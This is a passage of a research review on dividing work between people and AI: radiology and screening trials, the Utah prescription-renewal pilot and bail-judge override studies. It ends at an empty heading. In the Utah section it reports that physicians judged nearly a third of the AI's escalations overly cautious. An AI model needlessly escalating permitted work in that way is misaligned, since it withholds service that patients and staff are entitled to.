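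Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This fits the case for dividing work, but the researchers compared many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they treat the finding as a hypothesis to test. They also checked the AI agents on only 30 papers at each stage. Most of the AI systems in the analysis are probably older than those now in use, because the researchers accepted only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish.

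Another objection is that most participants had no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical participant judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without finding out which answers were right, so they couldn't discover when the model was reliable. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback on outcomes.

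Studies with feedback had an average *g* of 0.12, compared with −0.17 for those without, though either figure could be zero. The gap was wider when the model also explained its answers, with a *g* of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. An explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive unless people can check how such answers turn out.

No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about the studies with feedback might account for the difference. Still, the pattern fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition. Selective labels often leave reviewers in real offices without feedback too, so the pattern doesn't show that the 2024 average understates performance there.

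### The radiology experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested professionals under conditions close to their normal work, and measured what they could do without the model as well as with it. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The researchers varied two further pieces of information:

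| | No clinical history | Clinical history |
|---|---|---|
| **No model** | X-ray only | X-ray and history |
| **Model** | X-ray and model's probabilities | X-ray, history and model's probabilities |

The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The model was trained on 224,316 X-rays but had no access to histories, so the history counted as the radiologists' private information. In one version, 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments of each patient so that they would forget their earlier answers.

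Most conditions visible on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The results held up when they defined the right answer in several other ways.

The model was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients by how likely they were to have a condition. Seeing its probabilities reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the model's by 18.3%, but the radiologists became no more accurate on average and took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%.

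The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the model's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the model was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when its predicted probability was in the middle of the range. People who combine information correctly don't do worse, on average, when they have more of it, so the radiologists must have been combining it incorrectly.

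### Two errors in combining information

To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the radiologists' estimates. It uses odds, meaning the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(odds with the model) = *b* × log(*L*) + *d* × log(odds without the model).

*L* is the likelihood ratio, or how much more often the model makes such a prediction for patients who have the condition than for patients who don't. For someone who reasons correctly, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and they work out *L* given what they already know about the patient.

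The radiologists departed from this in two ways. In the best-fitting version of the equation, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so they gave the model's evidence much less weight than their own. They also treated the model's prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray. This is a form of correlation neglect, in which people count overlapping evidence as though each piece were new.

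In an invented example, one patient in five has a certain condition, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on the X-ray and raises her estimate to 50%, or even odds, so the shadow has multiplied the odds by four. The model's estimate is also 50%. If that estimate is based only on the same shadow, it gives her no new information and she should stay at 50%. If she treats it as new evidence anyway, she multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 80%.

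Now suppose the model's estimate is 2% instead, because of features of the image that she had not noticed and that are unrelated to the shadow. This new evidence divides the odds by about 12, so her estimate should fall from 50% to about 8%.

| Model's report | Correct estimate | Estimate if she treats the report as independent, at full weight | The same, with *b* = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, from the same shadow | 50% | 80% | 59% |
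| 2%, from separate features | 8% | 8% | 34% |

(The value of *d* makes no difference here, because the logarithm of even odds is zero.)

A radiologist who only underweights the model's prediction, as in the second row, moves her estimate in the right direction but not far enough, and is still better off than without the model. Double counting is harmful because it can lead her to change her estimate when she should leave it alone, or to move it the wrong way. When the model's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates, on average, while correct reasoning would have lowered them. Most patients don't have the condition, so a probability of 40% seems high. But it may be reassuring to a radiologist who has already noticed a suspicious shadow, because the model would usually give such a shadow a higher probability.

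In the first row, the underweighting limits the error from double counting. Training radiologists to trust the model more could therefore make them less accurate on such patients, unless they are also taught how much its evidence overlaps with theirs.

The evidence that uncertain predictions did harm comes directly from the randomised comparison. The explanation is less certain because it depends on the equation, although versions of the equation without double counting could not reproduce the harm. Radiologists did revise downwards when the model was confident that a condition was absent. This counts against another explanation that Agarwal and colleagues considered, that radiologists only revise upwards because they fear being sued if they rule something out.

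### A radiologist or the model, but rarely both

Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should read each X-ray. For each probability the model predicted, they estimated the harm from errors if the model decided alone, a radiologist decided alone, or a radiologist decided with the model's prediction. They inferred from the radiologists' treatment recommendations that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed condition. They then added $10 for a radiologist's time and chose the arrangement with the lowest total cost.

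When the model predicts with high confidence that a condition is absent, radiologists do better if they see its prediction, but the model alone does better still and costs nothing. When its prediction is uncertain, radiologists are more accurate than the model, and seeing the prediction makes them less accurate. An assisted radiologist is therefore seldom the best choice in either situation.

The detailed results cover airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs. If missing it costs less than $100, the model should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, radiologists should take more cases, up to 51%, and read most of those without seeing the model's prediction. Compared with having an unassisted radiologist read everything, dividing cases this way saves about half the radiologists' time and reduces the harm from errors.

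If radiologists combined information perfectly, assisted radiologists would take many more cases once a missed condition cost more than $100. The model would still decide 21% of cases alone at a cost of $10,000.

This boundary depends only on the model's output, like the confidence thresholds that failed for the self-employment claims in the benefit office. It works here because the researchers tested the radiologists on the same cases and found that the radiologists did better than the model where its confidence was low. If they had done worse, the calculation would have left those cases with the model.

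The radiologists who worked without the model read an ordinary mixture of patients. Agarwal and colleagues note that people might expect harder cases, and behave differently, if they knew a system had selected them. The assumption that they would behave the same remains untested.

### People who receive only deferred cases

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether it matters what people know about a deferred case. They used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, about 70% of which contain no animal. A model decided which photographs were empty and deferred the 1% on which people seemed likely to do better. Each of 198 people recruited online judged whether an animal was present in 80 deferred photographs, 20 with each of four messages.

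| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.)

Telling people about the deferral improved their accuracy, but showing them the model's prediction reduced it. The prediction was right about half the time, but a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points, while an incorrect one lowered it by 8.7. The photographs that were difficult for people tended to be difficult for the model too. Most people already agreed with the model when it was right, so seeing its prediction helped little, but they were guessing when it was wrong, and its prediction swayed them toward the wrong answer.

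The researchers chose the photographs so that the model would be right on only half of them. Across all the photographs it deferred, the model was right on 57.7%, so asking people would improve accuracy in practice by less than the 12 points between people's 61.9% and the model's 50%.

The benefit of the deferral message is also uncertain. All four messages appeared in the same session, so people may have concentrated on the photographs marked as deferred and hurried through the others. In an office where reviewers see only deferred cases, they can't use the label to decide which cases need more attention.

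Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, avoided this problem by giving separate groups different information. Their 196 participants, also recruited online, sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories such as bears and boats. The model deferred a photograph to a person when it estimated that the person was more likely than the model to classify it correctly. One group received a random selection of photographs. Two other groups received only deferred photographs, and only one of these two groups knew that the model had deferred them.

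Both groups given deferred photographs were more accurate than the group given random ones, and knowing about the deferral made no difference. People and the model together also did better than either alone. However, deferral may not have made anyone better at classifying a given photograph, because the model had picked out photographs that people find relatively easy. Participants given deferred photographs also felt more capable, and Hemmer and colleagues think this confidence explains their higher accuracy, but they may have felt capable because the photographs were easier for them.

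Hemmer's design is closer to a real reviewer's situation, so announcing a deferral probably has little effect on its own. The case for withholding the model's guess is stronger, since amateurs looking for animals and professional radiologists both did worse when they saw an uncertain prediction. A reviewer may still need to know the system's other findings, such as a mismatch between two dates on a claim.

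These results fit poorly with the theory of deferral, which usually assumes that each reviewer has a fixed accuracy on each kind of case. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the reviewer's answer depend on what the system shows. Its method decides together whether to ask a person, what to show them and how to combine their answer with the system's. The method has to learn from records of how people respond to different presentations, and an office that has always used the same screen won't have such records.

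### Who should do the delegating

In all these experiments, the model's side drew the boundary. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compared this with letting people draw it. In its two main experiments, 902 participants classified everyday images with help from a model that was at least as good as they were. In some conditions the model could pass images to the person, and in others the person could pass images to the model.

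A person and the model together did better than the model alone only when the model chose which images to pass to the person. Working together helped even when the people were not very good at the task, so they must have been more accurate than the model on the images it passed to them. The no-free-lunch theorem means nobody could have guaranteed this in advance.

When people chose which images to delegate to the model, the pair did no better than the model alone. The people weren't prejudiced against the model. Fügener and colleagues taught some of them a sensible rule, to keep the images they were sure of and delegate the rest. These participants followed it conscientiously, but it helped only slightly because they were bad at judging which of their own answers were right.

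This matters if reviewers can pull cases out of the automatic path when they have private information. An officer who pulls a case because she knows the claimant has telephoned is reporting a fact, and doesn't have to assess her own ability. If she pulls it because she feels sure she would decide it better, she is making the kind of judgment that Fügener and colleagues found unreliable. Their participants had no special training, but the researchers cite earlier work in which expertise did little to improve such self-knowledge.

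### Doctors and language models

Researchers have now run several experiments in which doctors diagnose patients with the help of a language model. The ones below all tested advice.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could consult a language model whenever they liked, in addition to their usual reference sources. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which 70 clinicians and a model each diagnosed cases independently, and the model then summarised where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed. In one version the model gave its diagnosis first, and in the other the clinician did.

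| Trial | How doctors used the model | Score without model | Score with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 doctors | As they liked | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors without it |
| 70 clinicians | Model's opinion first | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| 70 clinicians | Clinician's opinion first | 75% | 82% | 90% |

In the first trial, access to the model made no clear difference to doctors' scores, although the model alone did far better than they did. Many doctors with access must have ignored or failed to obtain answers that would have raised their scores. In the second trial, a structured procedure closed 10 of the 15 points between clinicians and the model when the model went first, and 7 when the clinician did. The remaining gap could be due to chance. The two trials used different cases and scoring, so the structure may not explain why their results differed. Neither trial found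 complementarity, and on these cases a hospital would have scored at least as well by using the model alone.

The format of a model's advice also seems to matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which doctors with a model's advice outperformed those without it. But two of the formats did not clearly help. A standard answer raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points (95% interval −1.8 to 11.8), and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0).

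Advice from a model may also reduce the differences between junior and senior doctors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease, first alone and then with a model's suggestions. Senior specialists did better than junior doctors at first, but not clearly better after both had seen the suggestions. With seven doctors at each level, the study could easily have missed a remaining difference. It also had no group that reconsidered the cases without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from a second try. If the suggestions do reduce the difference, a hospital that shows them to its doctors has less reason to send hard cases to a specialist.

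Written cases give the model an advantage because somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which facts to write down. The doctor and the model therefore start with the same information, as in Meehl's comparisons. A doctor at the bedside can ask another question or notice that the patient is short of breath. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment became more accurate when they received a clinical history that the model lacked, and doctors who could examine their patients might also become more accurate.

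## Simulations and trials of routing in medicine

Most of the evidence on routing in medicine comes from breast screening. Radiologists read hundreds of mammograms (breast X-rays) a week, and most show no cancer. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every scan, which is hard to sustain when radiologists are scarce. A model that could identify which scans need less attention would save a lot of work.

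### Replaying old scans

Researchers usually test such a model on old scans first. They collect scans with a record of both the radiologist's decision and the patient's later diagnosis, and run the model on them. If the model's confidence meets a set threshold, they score its answer. Otherwise, they score the radiologist's original decision. Together, these scores give the accuracy of a combined system that nobody has yet used, and trying another threshold takes almost no extra work.

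Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used German screening records to simulate a system with two thresholds. The model clears scans that score below the lower threshold and treats those above the upper threshold as suspicious. A single radiologist decides the scans in between. Leibig and colleagues call this approach decision referral. The table gives results for two screening sites that were not involved in building the model, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal scans. Sensitivity is the share of cancers detected, and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

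| Who decides | Normal scans cleared by the model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | None | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Referral, main setting | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Referral, set to save more reading | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Referral, set to catch more cancers | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

The model alone did worse than the radiologist on both measures, but the main referral setting did better than the radiologist on both. The model was more accurate than radiologists on the scans where it was most confident, and the remaining scans went to radiologists.

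CoDoC, a system from Google researchers, learns from past cases when a diagnostic model's confidence score is a good reason to defer to a clinician. It needs only the model's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis for each past case (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*). For each score, it compares how well clinicians and the model did on past cases with similar scores.

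Suppose 1,000 old scans scored about 0.4, which the model treats as normal, and ten of them showed cancer. The model missed all ten, while clinicians caught seven but also recalled 50 healthy women for more tests. Deferring such scans to clinicians is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm. Real records often contain too few cancers for a reliable comparison at each score, so CoDoC smooths the figures across neighbouring scores. The smoothing helped at an American hospital with few cancers in its data, but made almost no difference on large datasets.

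Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the scans of 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. Deferred scans went through the usual British process, in which two readers assess each scan and a third opinion can settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
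| CoDoC, set to catch more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

CoDoC cut the number of human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. With the setting that reduces false alarms, it did slightly better than the two readers on both sensitivity and specificity. These figures imply about a fifth fewer false alarms, although the paper's summary gives 25%. With the other setting, CoDoC would have caught about 14 more cancers but raised about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues count the specificity as no worse because they tolerate a drop of up to five percentage points, which is very generous when nearly everyone screened is healthy.

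They also tried CoDoC with five commercial models that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using records from 23,954 people in Dhaka. All five models were better than the radiologists. Deferring some cases to radiologists still improved three of them, raising specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but did not improve the two best. To find out whether a better boundary could have helped those two, the researchers used the test cases themselves to choose up to ten separate ranges of scores to defer. Even with this unfair advantage, deferral gave almost no improvement.

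Any hospital with suitable records could run this check before paying for reviewers. A negative result rules out only boundaries based on the model's score, so reviewers might still help if someone can find another way to identify the cases where review is useful.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay assumes that radiologists would have made the same decisions if a model had chosen their scans. But if a model cleared 63% of scans as normal, and those scans contained 3% of the cancers, cancer would be about 2.6 times as common in the scans left for radiologists. As in the galaxy experiment, this could change their accuracy. They might become more alert, or recall more healthy women because they expect to find cancer.

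Leibig and colleagues also assume that radiologists accept everything the model is confident about. Their proposed system warns a radiologist who clears a scan that the model rates as suspicious, and the replay counts every warning as accepted, including false alarms. Radiologists would miss some of the extra cancers if they dismissed correct warnings, but would do better than the replay predicts if they dismissed false ones.

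Outcomes can also be missing. The German data included only cancers found by screening, so when both original readers missed a cancer, the replay could not show whether the model would have caught it. The English data are better in this respect because they include cancers found later.

Routing can also create work elsewhere. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* replayed 275,900 cases with a model in place of one of the two readers. Human workload fell by 30.0% to 44.8%, but the share of cases needing arbitration to settle a disagreement between readers rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. Old records can't show how well arbitrators would cope with the extra cases.

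### The MASAI trial

A Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), tested routing on women attending screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard reading by two radiologists. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the standard group had 52,872.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure. The model gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists could see the score. For scans scoring 8 or more, they looked at the images first without and then with the model's marks on suspicious areas. They were told to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the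 finding was an obvious false alarm.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Some grow after a scan that showed no cancer, but others were already visible on it, so a screening method that misses more cancers should lead to more interval cancers.

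*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the reading workload.

| | AI-supported | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
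| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists therefore did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. The margin was 20% more interval cancers, or about 19 extra women in a group of this size. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The method narrowly passed because the top of that interval is below 1.20.

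The same interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers. Ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reproduces a press release that still describes a 12% reduction. There were 82 cases with AI-supported screening and 93 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

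The higher sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), but it also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, while interval cancers fell by only 11. If most of the additional cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen much further. Many of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that a later screening round would have caught, or that would never have caused harm. Finding such cancers still raises sensitivity, which is the share of all known cancers that screening found. However, 53 of the 76 were invasive. Among the rest, which had not spread into surrounding tissue, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade kind, which is the least likely to need treatment. Results from later screening rounds should show how many of the additional cancers the AI-supported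 method just found earlier.

### What MASAI tested

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read each scan, so the trial supports giving more human effort to riskier scans but does not show that any scan can safely go unread. Gommers says in the press release that the method still requires at least one radiologist.

The interim results for 39,996 women in the AI group show why leaving some scans unread is tempting. The last column uses Lång and colleagues' assumption that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour.

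| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 100 hours |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | About 4 hours |
| 10 (two readers) | 2,875 | 208 | About half an hour |

(The model gave no score for another 306 women.)

Leaving scans with scores of 1 to 7 unread would have removed about two thirds of the remaining readings and missed six of the 244 cancers found. Chance alone could make the number missed anything from about two to 13 in another group of the same size. Some women also told staff about a lump or another symptom, which was not available to the model. Such symptoms accounted for 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9. A programme that left scans unread would need another way to act on the symptoms women report.

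The trial also didn't isolate the effect of routing, because radiologists in the AI group had the scores, the marks and the instruction about the riskiest 1%. Routing alone is unlikely to explain the additional cancers detected, since it removed the second reader from 92% of scans. Lång and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which two readers found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one did. The AI's help with detection probably more than made up for losing the second reader. A trial that routed scans by score but hid the scores and marks from radiologists could separate the two effects.

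Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores because they expected this to reduce false alarms on low-risk scans and missed cancers on high-risk ones. A replay can't capture this change in behaviour, which may have helped here. The false-positive rate did not rise, but Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the model.

All the reading took place at one centre, with one type of X-ray machine, one AI system and 16 mostly experienced radiologists. Results from routine screening elsewhere are consistent with the study's findings. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review of AI in screening, reports results from PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women. Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. PRAIM was not a randomised trial, so differences between the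 women or their radiologists may explain part of the gap.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European approval for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested it on old X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Specialists judged 429 of the X-rays normal and 1,100 abnormal. The software cleared 120 of the normal X-rays and ten of the abnormal ones.

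The software caught 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, a higher share than the radiologists' original reports had. But about one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal, and it would have saved radiologists less than a tenth of their reading. In a clinic where most patients are healthy, a smaller share of the cleared X-rays would be abnormal, and radiologists would be saved more reading. This was another replay, so it does not show what happens to patients when nobody reads their X-rays.

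### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. State and federal law do not normally allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new one, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs. Doctronic also restricted the pilot to 191 common drugs and excluded injections. According to Medical Economics (2026), the AI checks for warning signs and drug interactions and passes the request to a physician if it finds something unusual or is uncertain. Pharmacists can also send any renewal to a Doctronic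 physician.

The pilot is meant to reduce human checking in stages. According to Healthesystems, a physician reviews renewals for 250 patients before they go to the pharmacy in the first phase, and physicians review the decisions for the next 1,000 patients afterwards in the second. Medical Economics instead describes 250 reviews for each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes checks on only 10% of cases in the second phase. Seven months after the agreement, the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician authorising every renewal.

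According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI escalated the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Escalate | 193 | 87 (thought it unnecessary) |

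When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97% of the renewals the AI recommended. This figure is biased in the AI's favor, because nobody asked for a second opinion when the first physician agreed with it.

These figures measure agreement, not whether patients were better off. The physicians worked for Doctronic and were reviewing the AI's recommendations, so automation bias may have raised the agreement rate. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had missed a reason to stop the drug that the patient's regular doctor knew about, the reviewer could miss it too. In May, the Utah office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the health records held by a patient's regular provider.

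About three months into the pilot, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But physicians were checking every renewal, and the number of patients was small. Even if none of the first 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 1.2%, which would be alarming for routine renewals.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals, given how many escalations physicians thought unnecessary. But with a looser threshold, the system would probably also approve some of the 193 cases that physicians thought were right to escalate, unless it can tell them apart from the unnecessary escalations. Doctronic could test whether it can by having physicians review a random sample blind, with each patient's full record.

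Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April called for its immediate suspension. The office did not suspend it, and later set up a joint working group with the board. By October, Utah's experiment also included pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

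## Records of human overrides in courts and public services

Courts and public agencies have let officials override risk scores for many years, which gives researchers hundreds of thousands of decisions to study. The official usually sees a score for every case, so the records concern advice and override, not deferral. They are still relevant to deferral because an official who overrides a score has picked out a case and claimed to know better. To check that claim, researchers have to estimate what would have happened if the official had followed the score.

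### Bail judges and their algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points-based algorithm rated each defendant's risk of missing court and of a new arrest, both from 1 to 6. It recommended detention only for defendants with the highest risk of a new arrest, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

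A judge may accept the algorithm's ranking of defendants and still override it, simply because she wants to release more people than it recommends. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. For judge *j*, the measure is

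Δ*M*ⱼ = *M*ⱼ − *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎,

where *M*ⱼ is the share of the judge's released defendants who missed court or had a new arrest, and *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎ is the share who would have done so if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. A judge who uses the algorithm's ranking with a different cut-off gets zero. A positive figure means that the judge's own choices made decisions less accurate.

The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a single measure of success is easier to defend for bail than for sentencing, where judges have several aims.

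### Estimating the missing outcomes

Court records show *M*ⱼ directly. They do not show *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎, because judges detained some of the low-scoring defendants whom the algorithm would have released.

Angelova and colleagues filled this gap by using the way the court assigned cases. Judges worked in rotating shifts, day and night, so chance largely determined which judge a defendant got. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some judges released many more than others.

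Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 90% see misconduct by 13% of those released, and judges who release 95% see misconduct by 13.5%. A straight line through these points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%. With everyone released, there would be no missing outcomes, so 14% is an estimate of the misconduct rate for the whole group. Repeating this for different cut-off scores gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

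By this estimate, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen whom to release at random.

The 70% figure is the least certain, with a 95% interval from about 41% to 97%. It depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if judges had released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those they did release. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, so the judges detained safer people than they released. But the 14.7% has a margin of error of about two points. If the true figure were 16.7%, about 21% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, and the judges would, on average, have chosen better than at random.

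The comparison with the algorithm is more secure. In one check, Angelova and colleagues extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and considered the best and worst possible outcomes for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Results were similar when missed hearings, new arrests and violent arrests were each considered separately. Without random assignment, the same records could only have shown that the share of judges doing worse was between 0% and 98%.

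### The judges who did better

About one judge in ten did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues wanted to find out what set these judges apart. They compared judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm with the rest, whom they called high-skill. The high-skill group probably includes some judges who were slightly worse than the algorithm.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded histories. Years of experience, political party and having a law degree made no clear difference to which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, although this estimate is imprecise because it is based on 62 judges.

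The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group's decisions, using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically, but the high-skill judges did better than their model and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's review, equations fitted to people's judgments usually beat the people, so the high-skill judges are an exception. They probably did better because they had information the algorithm lacked.

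All the judges received a written report with facts that the algorithm did not use. Low-skill judges were more likely to detain defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They also gave less weight to pretrial officers' warnings, which did predict misconduct. In a survey, low-skill judges attached more importance to race, while high-skill judges attached more to mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

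Low-skill judges also reacted more to unrelated events. After they heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while already on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. High-skill judges showed no clear change after such cases. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that the low-skill judges' drop was largest two shifts after the event, at about 12 points.

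Most of these judges decided before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and took place by video. Much of the information that only the judges used was therefore already on paper, and a better algorithm might have used it too. Judges who question defendants at length could have more to add.

High-skill judges may also have done well partly because of the conditions they set. They required money less often, and were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions. If those conditions prevented misconduct, the judges could have had better results without predicting more accurately who was dangerous. A court that wanted the same results would then need to copy their conditions as well as their choices about whom to release.

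Skill was fairly stable over time, with a correlation of 0.64 between a judge's performance in the first and second halves of the period after allowing for chance. A court might therefore want to let only its skilled judges override the algorithm, but identifying them would take a long time. High-skill judges' misconduct rates were 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size for one judge, a court would need records of about 4,000 released defendants, and the average judge in this study released about 500 in three and a half years. Low-skill judges' rates were 3.5 points higher than the algorithm's, a gap that about 900 releases would usually reveal, so the court could identify judges who should stop overriding much sooner than it could identify the skilled ones.

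### The Dane County trial

The randomised trial in Dane County seems to support the opposite conclusion. Ben-Michael and colleagues used 1,891 first-arrest cases to compare a judge alone, a judge with the risk tool's recommendation, and the tool alone.

The judge agreed with the tool slightly more often when shown its recommendation, but required cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without it. The judge's error rate did not clearly change. Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider literature in *Man and machine* and likewise finds that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

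Compared with the judge, the tool alone would have required cash bail from substantially more people who would not have committed a new crime. The judge's decisions were clearly better than the tool's if requiring bail needlessly is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime. At lower ratios, the data were insufficient to tell which was better. Llama 3, an openly available language model given the same facts as the tool, would also have required bail needlessly more often than the judge did.

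Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the best rule for when the judge should follow the tool. They were cautious, and recommended following it only where this would reduce errors even in the worst case consistent with the data. They found that the judge should follow the tool only when it flags a risk of violence and its other two scores are also fairly high. This rule would reduce the worst-case error rate by only 0.4 percentage points compared with ignoring the tool.

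### Why the two bail studies disagree

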